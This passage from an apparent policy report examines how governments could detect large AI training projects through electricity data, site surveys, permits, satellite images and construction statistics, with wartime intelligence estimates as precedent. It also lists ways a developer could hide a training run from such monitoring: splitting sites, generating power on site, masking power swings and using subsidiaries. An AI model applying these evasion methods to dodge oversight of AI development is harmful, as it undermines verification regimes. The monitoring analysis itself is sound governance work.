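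An unexplained variation of 1% is probably optimistic where data centers are already multiplying. Members of the U.S. Senate cited an EIA forecast that 2026 and 2027 would complete the strongest four years of growth in American electricity demand since 2000, with data centers as the "driving factor". Nobody can predict that growth to within 1% where most data centers are being built. A project is also harder to detect when its consumption is split between calendar years. If the large project started in early August, each of two annual figures would include only about 0.5 TWh of its consumption.

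Hourly figures can show a steady load that annual totals obscure, because a data center adds as much demand at 4 a.m. as at 4 p.m. Suppose a small grid area's demand normally ranges from 400 MW at night to 800 MW during the day. The large project would raise the night-time figure by 36% and the daytime figure by 18%. The increase would also appear in mild weather, when heating and air conditioning are less likely to obscure it. In the area run by PJM, the grid operator for much of the eastern United States, demand averages roughly 90,000 MW, so the same project would add less than 0.2%.

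### Surveys of individual sites

Agencies can get around the resolution problem by surveying sites directly. The EIA tried this in early 2024 with cryptocurrency miners, which run warehouses full of specialised computers. It had little idea how much electricity they used, so it obtained emergency clearance, without the usual public comment period, for a mandatory monthly survey of 82 companies.

The mining company Riot Platforms and an industry group, the Texas Blockchain Council, sued, arguing that there was no emergency and that the EIA had broken the Paperwork Reduction Act, which governs federal questionnaires. On February 23, 2024, about three weeks after the survey began, a federal judge in Texas temporarily blocked it. The EIA settled within days. It dropped the survey, agreed to destroy the answers it had received, and promised to seek public comment before any new attempt. The dispute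 was over procedure, and the court never ruled that the government lacked the power to ask miners about their electricity use.

The EIA moved more cautiously with data centers. On March 25, 2026, it announced three pilot studies, with online questionnaires in Texas and Washington state and interviews in Northern Virginia and Washington, DC (EIA, 2026). It identified 196 companies and asked each to report on at least one data center. Companies could decline, including any developer with something to hide. In a letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren two weeks after the announcement, the EIA explained that the type of clearance it was using required answers to be voluntary (EIA, 2026).

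On November 27 the EIA proposed a permanent annual survey, Form EIA-872. It would cover every American data center designed for at least 1 MW of computing equipment, according to the Federal Register notice as reported in Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026). The EIA expects 1,400 respondents to spend a total of 12,200 hours a year on the form, or just under nine hours each. The public has 60 days to comment, until January 26, 2027, a period the miners were not given. The notice does not list the questions or specify whether companies would have to answer.

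The threshold is low enough to include the small project's servers if they had a building to themselves. According to 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), the survey would also cover campuses whose buildings share power and cooling, so an operator could not avoid it by splitting a site into several small buildings. If the project rented space in a larger data center, its electricity would be counted in that site's total.

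Confidentiality would limit the survey's value to a monitor much more than the threshold would. The EIA plans to publish only aggregates and to collect the answers under a 2018 law on statistical confidentiality, which bars agencies from using identifiable answers for anything except statistics. So an AI regulator in the same government could not learn from the EIA which sites had doubled their consumption. The data would also arrive late, because the first round, in 2027, would cover the previous year. A 290-day run that began in January 2026 would end before the EIA sent out the first forms.

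A new law may produce more revealing figures. President Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act on December 3, according to the White House's *President Trump Signs Landmark Permitting Reform to Cut Energy Bills* (2026). 商傳媒 reports that the law requires the EIA to change Form 861 so that the regular statistics include computing sites. *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards, 2026) cites a Senate fact sheet from before the law's final passage that says the change would make utilities report their sales to data centers separately.

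If the EIA publishes the new category for each utility, as it does the existing ones, the figure for a utility with only one data center would reveal that site's annual consumption. Companies will probably object. Regulators in several states already restrict the release of consumption totals that cover fewer than 15 customers or in which one customer accounts for more than 15% of the total. A similar rule for the EIA's data would hide the sites that are easiest to single out, as happens with customs figures.

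Grid regulators are also starting to treat large computing sites as a separate group, because a big site that suddenly disconnects can destabilize the grid. In July, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered new standards from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability rules for the grid (Patel, 2026, *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*). NERC's draft covered computing loads of at least 50 MW connected at 100 kilovolts or more (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC and PJM sent FERC separate proposals in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*).

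商傳媒 reports that FERC has already approved a rule requiring utilities to enter customers of 50 MW or more in a registry of large loads. The registry remains unconfirmed, because the article summarizes foreign press coverage and links the rule to PJM, whose own proposal had only just reached FERC. A 50 MW cutoff would cover a site with about 34,000 H100s. It would also cover the large project if it were in one building, but not if the developer split it among three sites of 48 MW each.

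### Estimating consumption from buildings

Without site-level figures, researchers have to estimate data centers' electricity use from what they can observe. Fortune's *Data centers went from 3% of Oregon’s power use to 23%* (2026) describes a Harvard-led study of American hyperscale data centers, the warehouse-sized facilities that the largest cloud companies use. The researchers collected the locations and building footprints of 403 sites, then calculated the sites' theoretical electricity use from their power capacity. The total was about 82 TWh a year, or 2% of American electricity.

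That is an average load of 23 MW per site. The estimate is calculated from the sites' capacity rather than measured, so an error in the assumed utilization rate causes a proportional error in the total. If the true total were 10% higher, the extra 8 TWh could power six large projects for a year.

The study covers only hyperscale sites that the researchers could verify, so its estimate leaves out a lot of computing. The estimate is less than half of the 176 TWh that the Congressional Research Service gives for all data centers in 2023. In Virginia, the study's 142 sites used the equivalent of 15.5% of the electricity sold in the state in 2024. Dominion Energy, the state's largest electricity seller, estimates that data centers bought 28% of what its Virginia subsidiary sold in 2025. The different years and denominators probably don't explain all of the gap. Dominion's figure comes from its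 annual report to the SEC, so utilities' company accounts are another source of data center statistics.

The study estimated that data centers accounted for 18.6% of electricity sales in Oregon. The consultancy ECOnorthwest and the University of Virginia estimated their share at about 23% in 2025, up from 3% a decade earlier, and associated data centers with 96% of the growth in the state's electricity sales since 2020. Where data centers account for most of the growth, a monitor can use total sales growth as a rough measure of data center growth, but can't tell which sites are responsible.

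### What a data center's load looks like

Most commercial buildings use far more electricity during the day than at night. An AI data center runs its chips around the clock, so its electricity use is high and nearly constant. A utility can look for that pattern in its customers' meter readings.

Many other customers also have flat loads. Koopmanschap and Barten list cold-storage warehouses, telephone exchanges, paper mills, chemical plants and chip factories, among others. An aluminum smelter that makes 500,000 tonnes a year draws roughly 770 MW day and night, more than twice the projected load at Horinger. The number of customers with similar loads grows quickly as the project gets smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 MW, the power they assume for 10,000 H100s. The same estimate gives 10,000 to 30,000 data centers above 0.1 MW,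 and at that level the United States alone has millions of commercial customers whose load might look similar.

A smelter is at least easy to recognize from its buildings, but cryptocurrency mines are harder to rule out because, like data centers, they are sheds full of computers with large fans. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the EIA identified 137 of these mines in the United States, with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW and individual sites of up to 500 MW. At full power they would use 90 TWh a year, more than the Harvard-led estimate for all 403 hyperscale sites.

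Miners and AI developers respond differently to the price of electricity. At an assumed $80 per megawatt-hour, the large project's power would cost $11,600 an hour, while its chips would rent for $274,000 an hour at October's price, so switching them off to save on electricity would make no sense. Electricity is most of a miner's running cost, so mines often shut down for a few hours when prices spike. A site that keeps running through every price spike is therefore less likely to be mining. This test will become less reliable as more AI companies agree to reduce their load at busy times in return for a faster grid connection.

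### Training or serving users

Separating training from other AI work is harder still. A site that only answered users' questions would use more power in the afternoon than at night, while a training run's power use doesn't depend on the time of day. But operators don't like to leave chips idle, and they can fill the quiet hours with experiments or work that isn't urgent. The site's total load then stays flat, as if it were training all day. A service with users in every time zone would also have a flatter load than one with users in a single country.

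Power use during training has a more distinctive pattern over seconds, because all the chips in a run pause together to exchange results or save a copy of the model. Meta reported in 2024 that such pauses could change a data center's power use by tens of megawatts almost instantly while it was training its Llama 3 models. Meters that record hourly or every 15 minutes average out these swings. To detect them, a monitor would need a fast instrument at the site or its substation, which would require permission or covert access.

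The operator can also remove the pattern by using batteries to absorb the swings, or software that gives the chips pointless calculations during pauses so that their power use doesn't drop. Grid operators want companies to do both, because sudden swings can damage equipment. A developer could therefore disguise a training run using measures it has a legitimate reason to take.

Subtracting the electricity used to serve users from the site's total does not work well either. *Information is Power* (2026), from the American advocacy group ARI, notes that estimates of the energy per chatbot query range from 0.24 to 3 watt-hours. A service answering a billion queries a day would need an average of 10 MW at the low estimate and 125 MW at the high one. The difference is almost enough to power the large project. ARI proposes that Congress require data centers to report the electricity used for training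 and serving separately. This would give a regulator the breakdown, but the figures would come from the operator's own logs, and no electricity meter could confirm them.

### Power generated on site

Behind-the-meter power is electricity that a site generates and uses itself without passing it through the public grid's meters. Because a grid connection can take years, some developers generate their own power, as xAI did with gas turbines in Memphis. If the large project generated all its power this way, it would add nothing to the utility's sales or to hourly grid demand. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this a relatively easy way to defeat power monitoring at any scale.

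Laws could make the practice much more common. The *GRID Act*, a February 2026 U.S. Senate bill, would forbid companies to build or run a new data center unless all its energy came from sources separate from the grid. Under such a law, the utility statistics described above would not cover new data centers. A survey like Form EIA-872 would become more important, because data centers, rather than utilities, answer it, and the EIA asked about energy sources in its pilots.

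The EIA also keeps an inventory of American generators, but it has historically covered only grid-connected plants of 1 MW or more, so a plant that serves only the data center beside it could be missing. Another EIA form, which EIA (2026) proposed in March to extend, lists the air permits that states issue for generators and could help fill that gap.

Fuel use is easier to trace. If its turbines turn 36% of the gas's energy into electricity, the large project would burn about 32 million cubic feet of natural gas a day. That is only 0.035% of American consumption, but interstate pipelines have to post the volumes they schedule for each delivery point every day. A new delivery point that consistently took 32 million cubic feet a day would stand out within a week, far sooner than in any electricity statistics except the hourly ones. Pipelines that operate within a single state, including many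 in Texas, generally do not have to post these figures. The postings also don't show what the customer uses the electricity for.

Emissions records are less prompt. Burning that much gas would release about half a million tonnes of carbon dioxide over the 290-day run. The U.S. Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has required most sites that emit more than 25,000 tonnes a year to report their emissions, and a gas-powered site of about 6 MW would reach that level. But those reports are annual, and in September 2025 the EPA proposed to end them for most industries. The agency also publishes hourly emissions from large power plants, but the rules mainly cover generators that sell electricity, so a data center that used all the power it generated might not be included.

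Gas turbines are easier to track in trade statistics than servers, because turbines above 5 MW have their own six-digit HS code, 8411.82. The few companies that make the largest models also report their order numbers to investors. But a data center can instead use dozens of smaller engines or fuel cells, which come from many more suppliers.

A developer could also connect its site directly to an existing power plant, as Wasil and colleagues warned. The plant's generation would then exceed its deliveries to the grid by more than usual. A 1,000 MW plant that normally used 50 MW for its own pumps and fans would seem to be using 195 MW if it also supplied the large project. Anyone with figures for both generation and deliveries could see the difference, unless the plant's owner reported lower generation to match.

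## Construction spending, permits and satellite checks

A data center's owner usually starts paying builders years before the site uses much electricity, so a monitor can get earlier warning from construction records than from a utility's meters. National statistics measure the overall pace of building, while permits and satellite images cover individual sites.

### The U.S. Census Bureau's monthly figures

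The U.S. Census Bureau estimates the amount of construction work done nationwide each month. In July 2024, after years of requests from construction companies and others, it began publishing a separate figure for data centers, according to NAIOP's *Diving Deeper Into Construction Spending*. The figure appears in a file of historical data on private construction, but the monthly press release still includes data centers under offices.

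Spending on data center construction reached an annual rate of $105.2 billion in October 2026, up 8% from September and 93.9% from a year earlier (Peck, 2026, *Data center boom stays red-hot*). An annual rate is one month's spending, adjusted for the time of year and multiplied by twelve, so builders did about $8.8 billion of work that month. The bureau published this figure, the latest so far, on December 1, 31 days after the month ended. The 2025 government shutdown delayed this series as well as the trade figures. KPMG's report on October 2025, *Construction spending rebounded in October* (2026), is dated January 21, 82 days after that month ended.

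According to the notes to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Construction Spending*, staff choose private projects from lists compiled by Dodge Data & Analytics. They take every project worth $100 million or more, half of those worth $10 million to $100 million, and generally smaller shares of cheaper ones. Each month until a project is complete, they ask its owner how much work the builders did.

Owners do not have to answer the survey. In 2025 the response rate for private nonresidential projects was 17.9%, and the bureau estimated 77.8% of the value itself. It bases each estimate on the project's cost and start date, and assumes that work progressed at the same pace as on similar projects whose owners replied. If the owner of a huge AI data center did not reply, the bureau would therefore assume a typical pace, even if construction was going twice as fast as usual or had stopped. The bureau also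 adds 25% to its private nonresidential estimates to allow for projects missing from Dodge's lists. This makes the national total more realistic but does not identify the missing projects.

Revisions can be large. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Monthly Construction Spending, December 2025* (2026) put private office construction, including data centers, at an annual rate of $90.0 billion for September 2025. By November 2026, the bureau's *Monthly Construction Spending, September 2026* (2026) gave $104.4 billion for the same month, 16% more. Much of the change probably came from the annual revision published with the May 2026 figures. Engineering Inc.'s *New Data Signals Shift from Manufacturing to Digital Infrastructure* (2026) notes that this revision changed seasonally adjusted figures as far back as January 2019.

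Revisions can also change the apparent dates of turning points. Building Design+Construction's *Data center construction spending outpaces office market for the first time* dates the crossover to December 2025, but the later data in Peck's chart put it in April 2025. Different seasonal adjustments might explain part of the eight-month gap.

The series covers buildings but excludes servers and other hardware (Our World in Data, 2026), so it leaves out most of the cost of an AI data center. Phillips (2026), in *Data center construction spending surged in July*, puts construction at roughly 20% of the total. Epoch AI's cost model implies 32%, or $12 billion of an estimated $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, but its construction figure also includes land and utility works.

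At $12 billion per gigawatt, a building for the large reference project would cost about $1.6 billion. Spread over an average construction time of 2.6 years, that is $50 million a month, or 0.6% of October's spending. The revision to the September 2025 figure for office construction added $1.2 billion, 24 times the building's monthly cost.

The published tables do not identify individual sites. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Selected Private Nonresidential Construction Put in Place* gives annual figures for four regions and nine smaller divisions, one of which combines Texas with Arkansas, Louisiana and Oklahoma. The table also groups computer centers with ordinary office buildings. The bureau knows which projects it has surveyed, but it withholds any figure that would let readers work out what one owner spent.

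### What permits reveal

Permit applications describe individual sites, and many American local governments publish them online. The table lists four records that a monitor could look for.

| Record | What it can reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Building permit | Address, floor plans, number of buildings | The developer may change its plans |
| Air-quality permit | Number and size of generators and gas turbines | Backup power may cover only part of the site |
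| Water permit | Type and capacity of cooling | Some cooling systems use little water |
| Grid connection request | How much power the developer wants | A developer may apply in several places |

Air-quality permits are especially useful because almost every data center needs one for its diesel backup generators. Epoch AI finds that permit applications often include blueprints, the number of planned buildings and the owner's name. Gas turbines need air permits too, so these records can show some of the on-site power that grid statistics miss.

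Permits can also show how much heat a site can remove, which is a good guide to how much computing equipment it can run because chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat. A permit document for a Google data center in Omaha, Nebraska, lists a cooling capacity of 144,480 gallons of water per minute. By an industry rule of thumb, three gallons per minute can remove 4,396 watts of heat, so the full flow can remove about 212 MW. Epoch AI independently estimated 210.5 MW from a satellite image by counting the building's seven cooling towers and measuring their fans. If the whole site uses at most 1.2 times as much power as its computers, as Epoch AI assumes for Google, the computers in this one building could draw between 176 and 212 MW, which is enough for the large project.

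Grid connection requests can come even earlier than building permits. The average wait for a connection in the largest American data center markets is at least four years, according to an estimate by the property company JLL cited by CoStar. But developers sometimes request connections in several places and build in only one, so adding up the requests overstates future demand.

### Estimating power from backup generators

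Suppose an air-quality permit lists 60 diesel generators of 3 MW each. The site's peak demand is

P = n × g × (1 − r) / b

where n is the number of generators, g is the capacity of each, r is the share kept as spares, and b is the share of the site's peak demand that the remaining generators can supply. Under the assumptions for the reference projects, each H100 needs about 1.45 kW, including its share of the server, network and cooling. The permit gives n and g, but the analyst usually has to guess r and b.

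| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total generator capacity | 180 MW | 180 MW | 180 MW |
| Share kept as spares (r) | one-third | one-sixth | none |
| Share of demand with backup (b) | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Site's peak demand (P) | 120 MW | 150 MW | 360 MW |
| H100s the site could run | 83,000 | 103,000 | 248,000 |

The middle estimate is very close to the large project, but the same permit could be for a site more than twice as big. Most of the uncertainty comes from b, because developers have often bought enough generators to run the whole site, but Epoch AI finds that the largest AI data centers increasingly have much less backup. One likely reason is that a training run can restart from a saved copy after a power cut, while a chatbot has to keep answering its users. An analyst can narrow the range by comparing the generators with the cooling equipment or the grid connection.

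This method would not reveal the small project, which needs about 1.5 MW. A single generator could supply that much power, and many hospitals have one that size.

### Subsidiaries and confidentiality agreements

Developers often apply for permits through subsidiaries with unfamiliar names. xAI sought its Memphis turbine permit through CTC Property LLC, and Meta used the name Laidley LLC for its Hyperion data center in Louisiana. Searching a permit database for "xAI" or "Meta" could miss both projects. Company registers sometimes reveal who owns a subsidiary. The design of the buildings can also help identify the developer. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch AI's researchers searched satellite images for freshly cleared land and found buildings that matched an Amazon site in Indiana.

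Local officials often sign confidentiality agreements before a developer tells them about a project, and companies may treat their water and electricity use as trade secrets. In 2021, the city of The Dalles, Oregon, sued to keep Google's water use from *The Oregonian*. The city gave up the case more than a year later and released records showing that Google used over a quarter of the city's water. A domestic AI regulator could probably obtain such records despite these agreements if the law gave it the power, but a foreign verifier would have to rely on what the city published.

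### Chinese approvals and tenders

Developers in China register investment projects with local planning authorities. A project that would use at least 5 GWh of electricity a year generally also needs an energy-conservation review, and local governments publish many of the decisions. The small project's hardware would use about 13 GWh if it ran all year, so constructing a new building for it would require a review, but renting chips would not.

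State-owned companies and government agencies also publish invitations to bid (tenders) to supply equipment, which sometimes list the number and type of servers. Private companies such as ByteDance can usually buy hardware without a public tender. Tenders are therefore most useful for tracking state purchases that do not appear in company accounts.

In July 2025, Bloomberg used investment approvals, tenders and company filings to identify plans for more than 115,000 Nvidia chips at about three dozen data centers in western China. That would be more chips than the large project needs, although they would be spread over many sites. Bloomberg could not establish that the companies had obtained the chips. Chinese authorities could withhold such documents for a sensitive project, so a treaty verifier could not treat a missing approval as evidence that nobody was building.

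### Epoch AI's database of sites

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) describes the first version of the database, which covered 13 American sites with about 15% of the world's AI computing power. Thirteen months later, coverage had reached the 46% given earlier.

Epoch AI's researchers learn about many sites from news reports, company announcements and other databases, then study each one using permits, company statements and satellite images. They also find some by accident, as when they were looking for a Meta data center in an Ohio business park and discovered new Amazon and Microsoft sites nearby.

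To distinguish a data center from a warehouse or factory, they look for a combination of outdoor cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. They then estimate the computers' power from the cooling equipment:

computer power = capacity of each cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

The overhead accounts for heat from other equipment, such as lighting and power supplies. The researchers estimate each unit's capacity from its type, its size and the number and diameter of its fans, using specifications for hundreds of products. If they do not know which chips a site contains, they infer it from the site's owner and opening date. For example, they would assume that a Microsoft site that opened in the second quarter of 2025 used Nvidia's B200.

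Specifications suggest that the cooling estimate could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. When Epoch AI checked its estimates against reference values from other evidence, they were between 77% and 118% of those values. This range probably overstates the method's accuracy at new sites, because Epoch AI had used the reference data to adjust the model. More broadly, Epoch AI estimates that its power figure for a site is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time.

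For a site with 100,000 H100s, an error of that size could produce an estimate anywhere from about 71,000 to 140,000. That would be enough to tell the site apart from one with 10,000 chips. But if a treaty banned clusters of more than 100,000, a verifier would need better evidence before accusing anyone of breaking the limit.

The researchers reduce these errors by comparing several sources. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, estimates from six sources ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, and the researchers settled on 147 MW. Misidentifying equipment can cause a much larger error. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, they first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and calculated 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of its size. Amazon's standard data centers are also hard to assess because their cooling fans are not visible from above, even though one building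 can hold tens of thousands of chips.

Epoch AI's other figures are not always an independent check on its data center analysis. For example, it estimates how many chips xAI owns from its analysis of xAI's data centers, so if that analysis missed a building, the ownership estimate would also miss the chips inside it. The database also often cannot show who rents the computers at a site, because cloud companies keep many of those arrangements secret.

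### Ajman and Memphis

Satellite images can show when a company's public statements are wrong. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares images with company announcements and permits for two sites.

The first is a 100 MW data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Its developer, Khazna, announced on October 15, 2024 that it had broken ground. A free satellite image from the day before, with ten-meter pixels, shows the site's outline and disturbed soil, so the announcement was accurate.

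Khazna's next claim matches the satellite images much less closely. On April 21, 2025, it said that the steel structures were complete, but an image from April 3 shows that builders had not finished the foundations, and images from late May and June show them still laying what appears to be concrete. Metal supports were only nearing completion in late August. The Federation acknowledges that Khazna might have meant something else by "steel structures".

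Khazna originally said the data center would be operational by the third quarter of 2025. In April it gave a date of December 2026 for the first phase, at least fifteen months later. A monitor who believed the first announcement would have counted 100 MW of capacity that did not exist.

The Federation reports that in 2024 xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines at Colossus, in Memphis, but that aerial photographs showed 35 at the site by April 2025. The Federation calls this a clear violation, but county officials had taken the view that temporary turbines needed no permit for their first 364 days. Someone who counted only the permitted turbines would have missed 20 of the 35.

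xAI began removing turbines after public complaints, and in July 2025 it received approval for 15 permanent ones. A satellite image from October 19 shows 12. A photograph like this can confirm how many turbines are present but not how many are running. Thermal images can help with that. SatVu, a commercial satellite company, launched a thermal satellite in March 2026 that can distinguish features about 3.5 meters across.

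Utility statements made the power estimates for Colossus more precise. Estimates based on the cooling equipment alone ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published capacity of 300 MW. The local utility had published a map showing an 8 MW substation and the location of a planned 150 MW one. The Federation found a third substation in a later image and inferred from its size that it could also supply about 150 MW, which matched the additional 150 MW that xAI had requested.

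A government could afford to take regular satellite images of known construction sites. BloombergNEF's *AI Data Center Build Advances at Full Speed* (2026) counted 831 data center sites under construction worldwide in the third quarter of 2025, with a combined capacity of over 23 GW. The Federation says a recent high-resolution image costs hundreds to several thousand dollars. At an assumed $1,000 each, monthly images of all 831 sites would cost about $10 million a year. But small or disguised sites might not be on the list, and finding them would be much harder than watching known ones.

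### How long construction takes

How much warning these records give depends on how quickly developers build. An American data center takes an average of 4.8 years from investment decision to groundbreaking and another 2.6 years to begin operating, according to BloombergNEF figures in 凤凰网's *数据中心开工放缓，美国进口拖累或推迟至2029年* (2026). The second and third rows below come from subtracting the planning time from the total development time in BloombergNEF's *Six Things to Know About BNEF's New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026).

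| Project or group | Stage | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Average American data center | Groundbreaking to operation | 2.6 years |
| Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet and Amazon | Construction | 2.3 years |
| Other American developers | Construction | 2.7 years |
| Large AI sites in Epoch AI's database | Start of construction to 1 GW | 1 to 3.6 years |
| Khazna's Ajman site | Groundbreaking to planned first phase | about 2.2 years |
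| Colossus, first 100,000 chips | Installation in an existing factory | 122 days |

Developers usually install servers after the building is complete and the racks are in place, so construction records can help predict hardware imports. 凤凰网 reports a Bloomberg forecast that projects started in 2025 and 2026 will account for most of the growth in American data center imports in 2027 and 2028.

Plans are a less reliable guide to future computing capacity than visible progress. JLL found that 57% of data center projects worldwide were delayed by at least three months in 2025, according to CoStar. BloombergNEF found that 52 of the 100 largest planned American projects belonged to companies that had never built a data center. A monitor that counted all their permits as future capacity would probably overestimate it by a wide margin.

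Colossus shows how short the warning can be. xAI says it installed the first 100,000 H100s, as many as the large reference project needs, in 122 days. Because xAI used an empty factory, satellites could detect only changes such as added cooling and power equipment, not land clearing or a new main building. If a similar project began on October 1, the first national construction figures to include it would come out around December 1, when the work would already be half finished.

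## Estimating German and Soviet arms programs from economic data

Governments have long used economic data to estimate secret arms programs. In the 1930s, Britain studied Germany's raw materials and factories to assess its rearmament. During the Second World War, the Allies estimated German weapons output from serial numbers, and the U.S. Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) estimated Soviet defense spending for most of the Cold War. German and Soviet sources later made it possible to check much of this work.

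### Raw materials and German rearmament

After the First World War, the Treaty of Versailles forbade Germany to have tanks or an air force. In 1931 Britain set up the Industrial Intelligence Centre under Desmond Morton, an intelligence officer, to study how well other countries' industries could support a war. Germany soon became its main subject.

Germany kept its arms contracts secret, but it had to import much of its iron ore, oil and rubber, and its suppliers kept their own trade records. An analyst could use these to estimate how much of a material Germany had for weapons:

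material for weapons = domestic output + imports + stocks used − civilian needs

Civilian needs are the hardest part to estimate. Suppose a country has 20 million tonnes of steel a year and civilians need 15 million, leaving 5 million for weapons. If the government makes civilians manage with 12 million, 8 million tonnes are left for weapons, which is 60% more with no change in output or imports.

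The centre also studied industrial capacity, such as factories and their workforces. Capacity limits arms production, but a factory may be half idle or switch from tractors to tanks.

According to Wark's *The Ultimate Enemy*, British intelligence agencies as a whole first badly underestimated German rearmament and then greatly overestimated it. Just before the war they changed their minds again and decided, largely on faith, that Britain would win.

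British strategy relied on a naval blockade, and economic analysis encouraged faith in it, because the centre thought the German economy was already close to its limits in 1939. The historian Bennett writes that Morton sat on, or sent the centre's reports to, all the committees considering defensive and counter-offensive measures.

When war began, the centre became part of the new Ministry of Economic Warfare. The ministry calculated that Germany would need at least 9 million tonnes of Swedish iron ore in the first year to avoid an industrial breakdown. But Germany's sources of supply changed in 1940, when it bought oil and grain from the Soviet Union and captured the iron mines of Lorraine in France.

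Germany tripled its war production between 1941 and 1944 despite heavy bombing (Harrison, *How Much Did the Soviets Really Spend on Defence?*, 2003). In *War of attrition* (2025), Harrison and Voth find that both Britain and Germany adapted to economic warfare by shifting the burden onto civilians. Similarly, a government could free AI chips for training by cutting the computing available to ordinary users, which would make it hard for a monitor to estimate how many chips the country could spare.

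### Serial numbers on captured equipment

Allied estimates of German arms production were poor in the early years of the war. *An Empirical Approach to Economic Intelligence in World War II* (Ruggles and Brodie, 1947) explains that analysts either extrapolated prewar figures or calculated how much equipment the German army ought to have, given its estimated size. Secret sources and prisoners supplied so many contradictory reports that an analyst could find support for almost any estimate of a given factory's production.

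In early 1943, the Economic Warfare Division of the American Embassy in London began studying the markings on captured equipment instead. It started with about 2,000 tires, taken from supply dumps in North Africa and aircraft shot down over Britain. Each tire had a serial number and a two-letter date code. The codes were simple because manufacturers only wanted to stop customers from seeing how old a tire was. One company, Fulda, used the letters of "Fulda Munster" for January to December.

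Statisticians now estimate a total from serial numbers with the formula

N = m(1 + 1/k) − 1

where m is the highest serial number seen, k is how many numbers have been seen, and N is the estimated total. *The German Tank Problem with Multiple Factories* (2024) describes this as the best linear unbiased estimator, which means that it is right on average and varies less than any other unbiased estimator of the same simple type. It assumes that the numbers run consecutively from 1 and that every item is equally likely to turn up.

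Suppose an army captures five tanks numbered 12, 31, 58, 67 and 90. The formula gives 90 × 1.2 − 1, or 107 tanks. The five tanks leave 85 unseen numbers below 90, an average gap of 17, so the true total is probably about 17 above the highest number seen. If there are 107 tanks, the standard error of an estimate from five of them is about 18. With 20 tanks it falls to about 5.

Ruggles and Brodie describe analysts using the same reasoning to estimate production of the Panther tank shortly before D-Day, though they do not give the formula. The Western Allies had only two Panthers to examine, each with 48 rubber-tired wheels. Tire makers numbered their molds from 1 and marked each tire with its mold number. The analysts had about 20 tires from one maker, and the highest mold number was 77. They estimated that the maker had 80 molds, which is also what the formula gives.

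British manufacturers told the analysts how many tires a mold could produce. After allowing for replacement tires, the analysts estimated that Germany was making 270 Panther tanks a month by February 1944. German records later showed that Germany made 276 that month.

The method also did well for other equipment.

| Product and period | Serial-number estimate | Other Allied estimates | German records |
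|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks, June 1940 | 169 a month | 1,000 a month | 122 a month |
| Tanks, June 1941 | 244 a month | 1,550 a month | 271 a month |
| Tanks, August 1942 | 327 a month | 1,550 a month | 342 a month |
| Tires, early 1943 | 175,500 a month | 900,000–1.2 million a month | 186,100 a month (1943 average) |
| Trucks, 1942 | 97,300 a year | about 200,000 a year | 79,827 a year |

The tank comparison is slightly unfair to the other analysts, whose figures come from an August 1942 report. The serial-number work began the following year and could use equipment captured later. Its estimate of June 1940 production came far too late to affect decisions in 1940, but the serial-number analysts became much faster with practice. By January 1945 they knew how many Panthers Germany had made in November, because gearbox numbers ran in unbroken series and one or two new tanks were enough to update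 the estimate.

Applying the formula directly to tank chassis numbers would have given the wrong answer, because manufacturers started a new block of 100 numbers for each new model, even if they had not finished the previous block. The analysts noticed that 42% of the Mark II numbers in their sample fell in the first quarter of a block and only 10% in the last quarter. They used this pattern to estimate how many of the numbers belonged to real tanks.

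The samples were not random either. Aircraft tires made up about 15% of German production but almost 60% of the first sample, because so many came from aircraft shot down over England. The analysts corrected for this by treating aircraft and truck tires separately.

They had less success with assault guns, underestimating 1942 production by 71%. Few people in the field had recorded the markings on these vehicles, and one collector had a reputation for favoring Panther tanks. The first estimate of V-2 rocket production was 65% too low because the Germans had numbered their experimental rockets in a separate series.

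The analysts estimated from serial numbers on components that Germany had made 18,000 V-1 flying bombs in June and July 1944. It had probably made no more than 6,000, because a shortage of sheet metal was delaying final assembly. Estimates of AI chip production based on memory or packaging could be too high for the same reason if a shortage of some other part is delaying the finished chips.

Serial numbers might still help estimate Huawei's AI chip production, which is very uncertain. A monitor would need numbers from a representative sample of its chips, and chips seized from smugglers or sold secondhand might not be representative. Huawei could also defeat the method by numbering its chips at random.

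### Building up Soviet spending from weapons and troops

The Soviet Union published a defense budget, but it was obviously too small. The CIA therefore estimated Soviet spending from the forces themselves, using what analysts called the building-block method. They counted or estimated the tanks, missiles, soldiers and other resources that the Soviet Union used each year, multiplied each quantity by a price, and added up the results:

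total cost = q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + q₃p₃ + ...

where each q is a quantity and each p is its price. With American prices, the total was what the United States would have had to pay for the same forces. With Soviet prices, it was an estimate of what they cost the Soviet economy. When analysts did not know a Soviet price, they converted the dollar price into rubles at an estimated ratio.

The choice of prices can greatly change an estimate of military spending. Suppose that 1,000 tanks would cost $500 million in the United States. Their estimated cost to the Soviet Union is 200 million rubles at a ratio of 0.4 rubles to the dollar, and 400 million at 0.8.

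CIA's *A Dollar Cost Comparison of Soviet and US Defense Activities 1966-76* put Soviet activities in 1976 at about $120 billion in 1975 prices, roughly a third more than the United States spent. But dollar totals can overstate what the Soviet Union spent, because it relied on poorly paid conscripts. Pricing four million of them at an American salary of $10,000 adds $40 billion to the total, however little the Soviet Union paid them.

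### The 1976 revision and the dispute over it

In May 1976 the CIA sharply raised its ruble estimates. *CIA's Analysis of the Soviet Economy*, by the former CIA economist Noren, gives the old and new figures.

| | Estimate a year earlier | May 1976 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Spending in 1970 | 29 billion rubles | 40–50 billion rubles |
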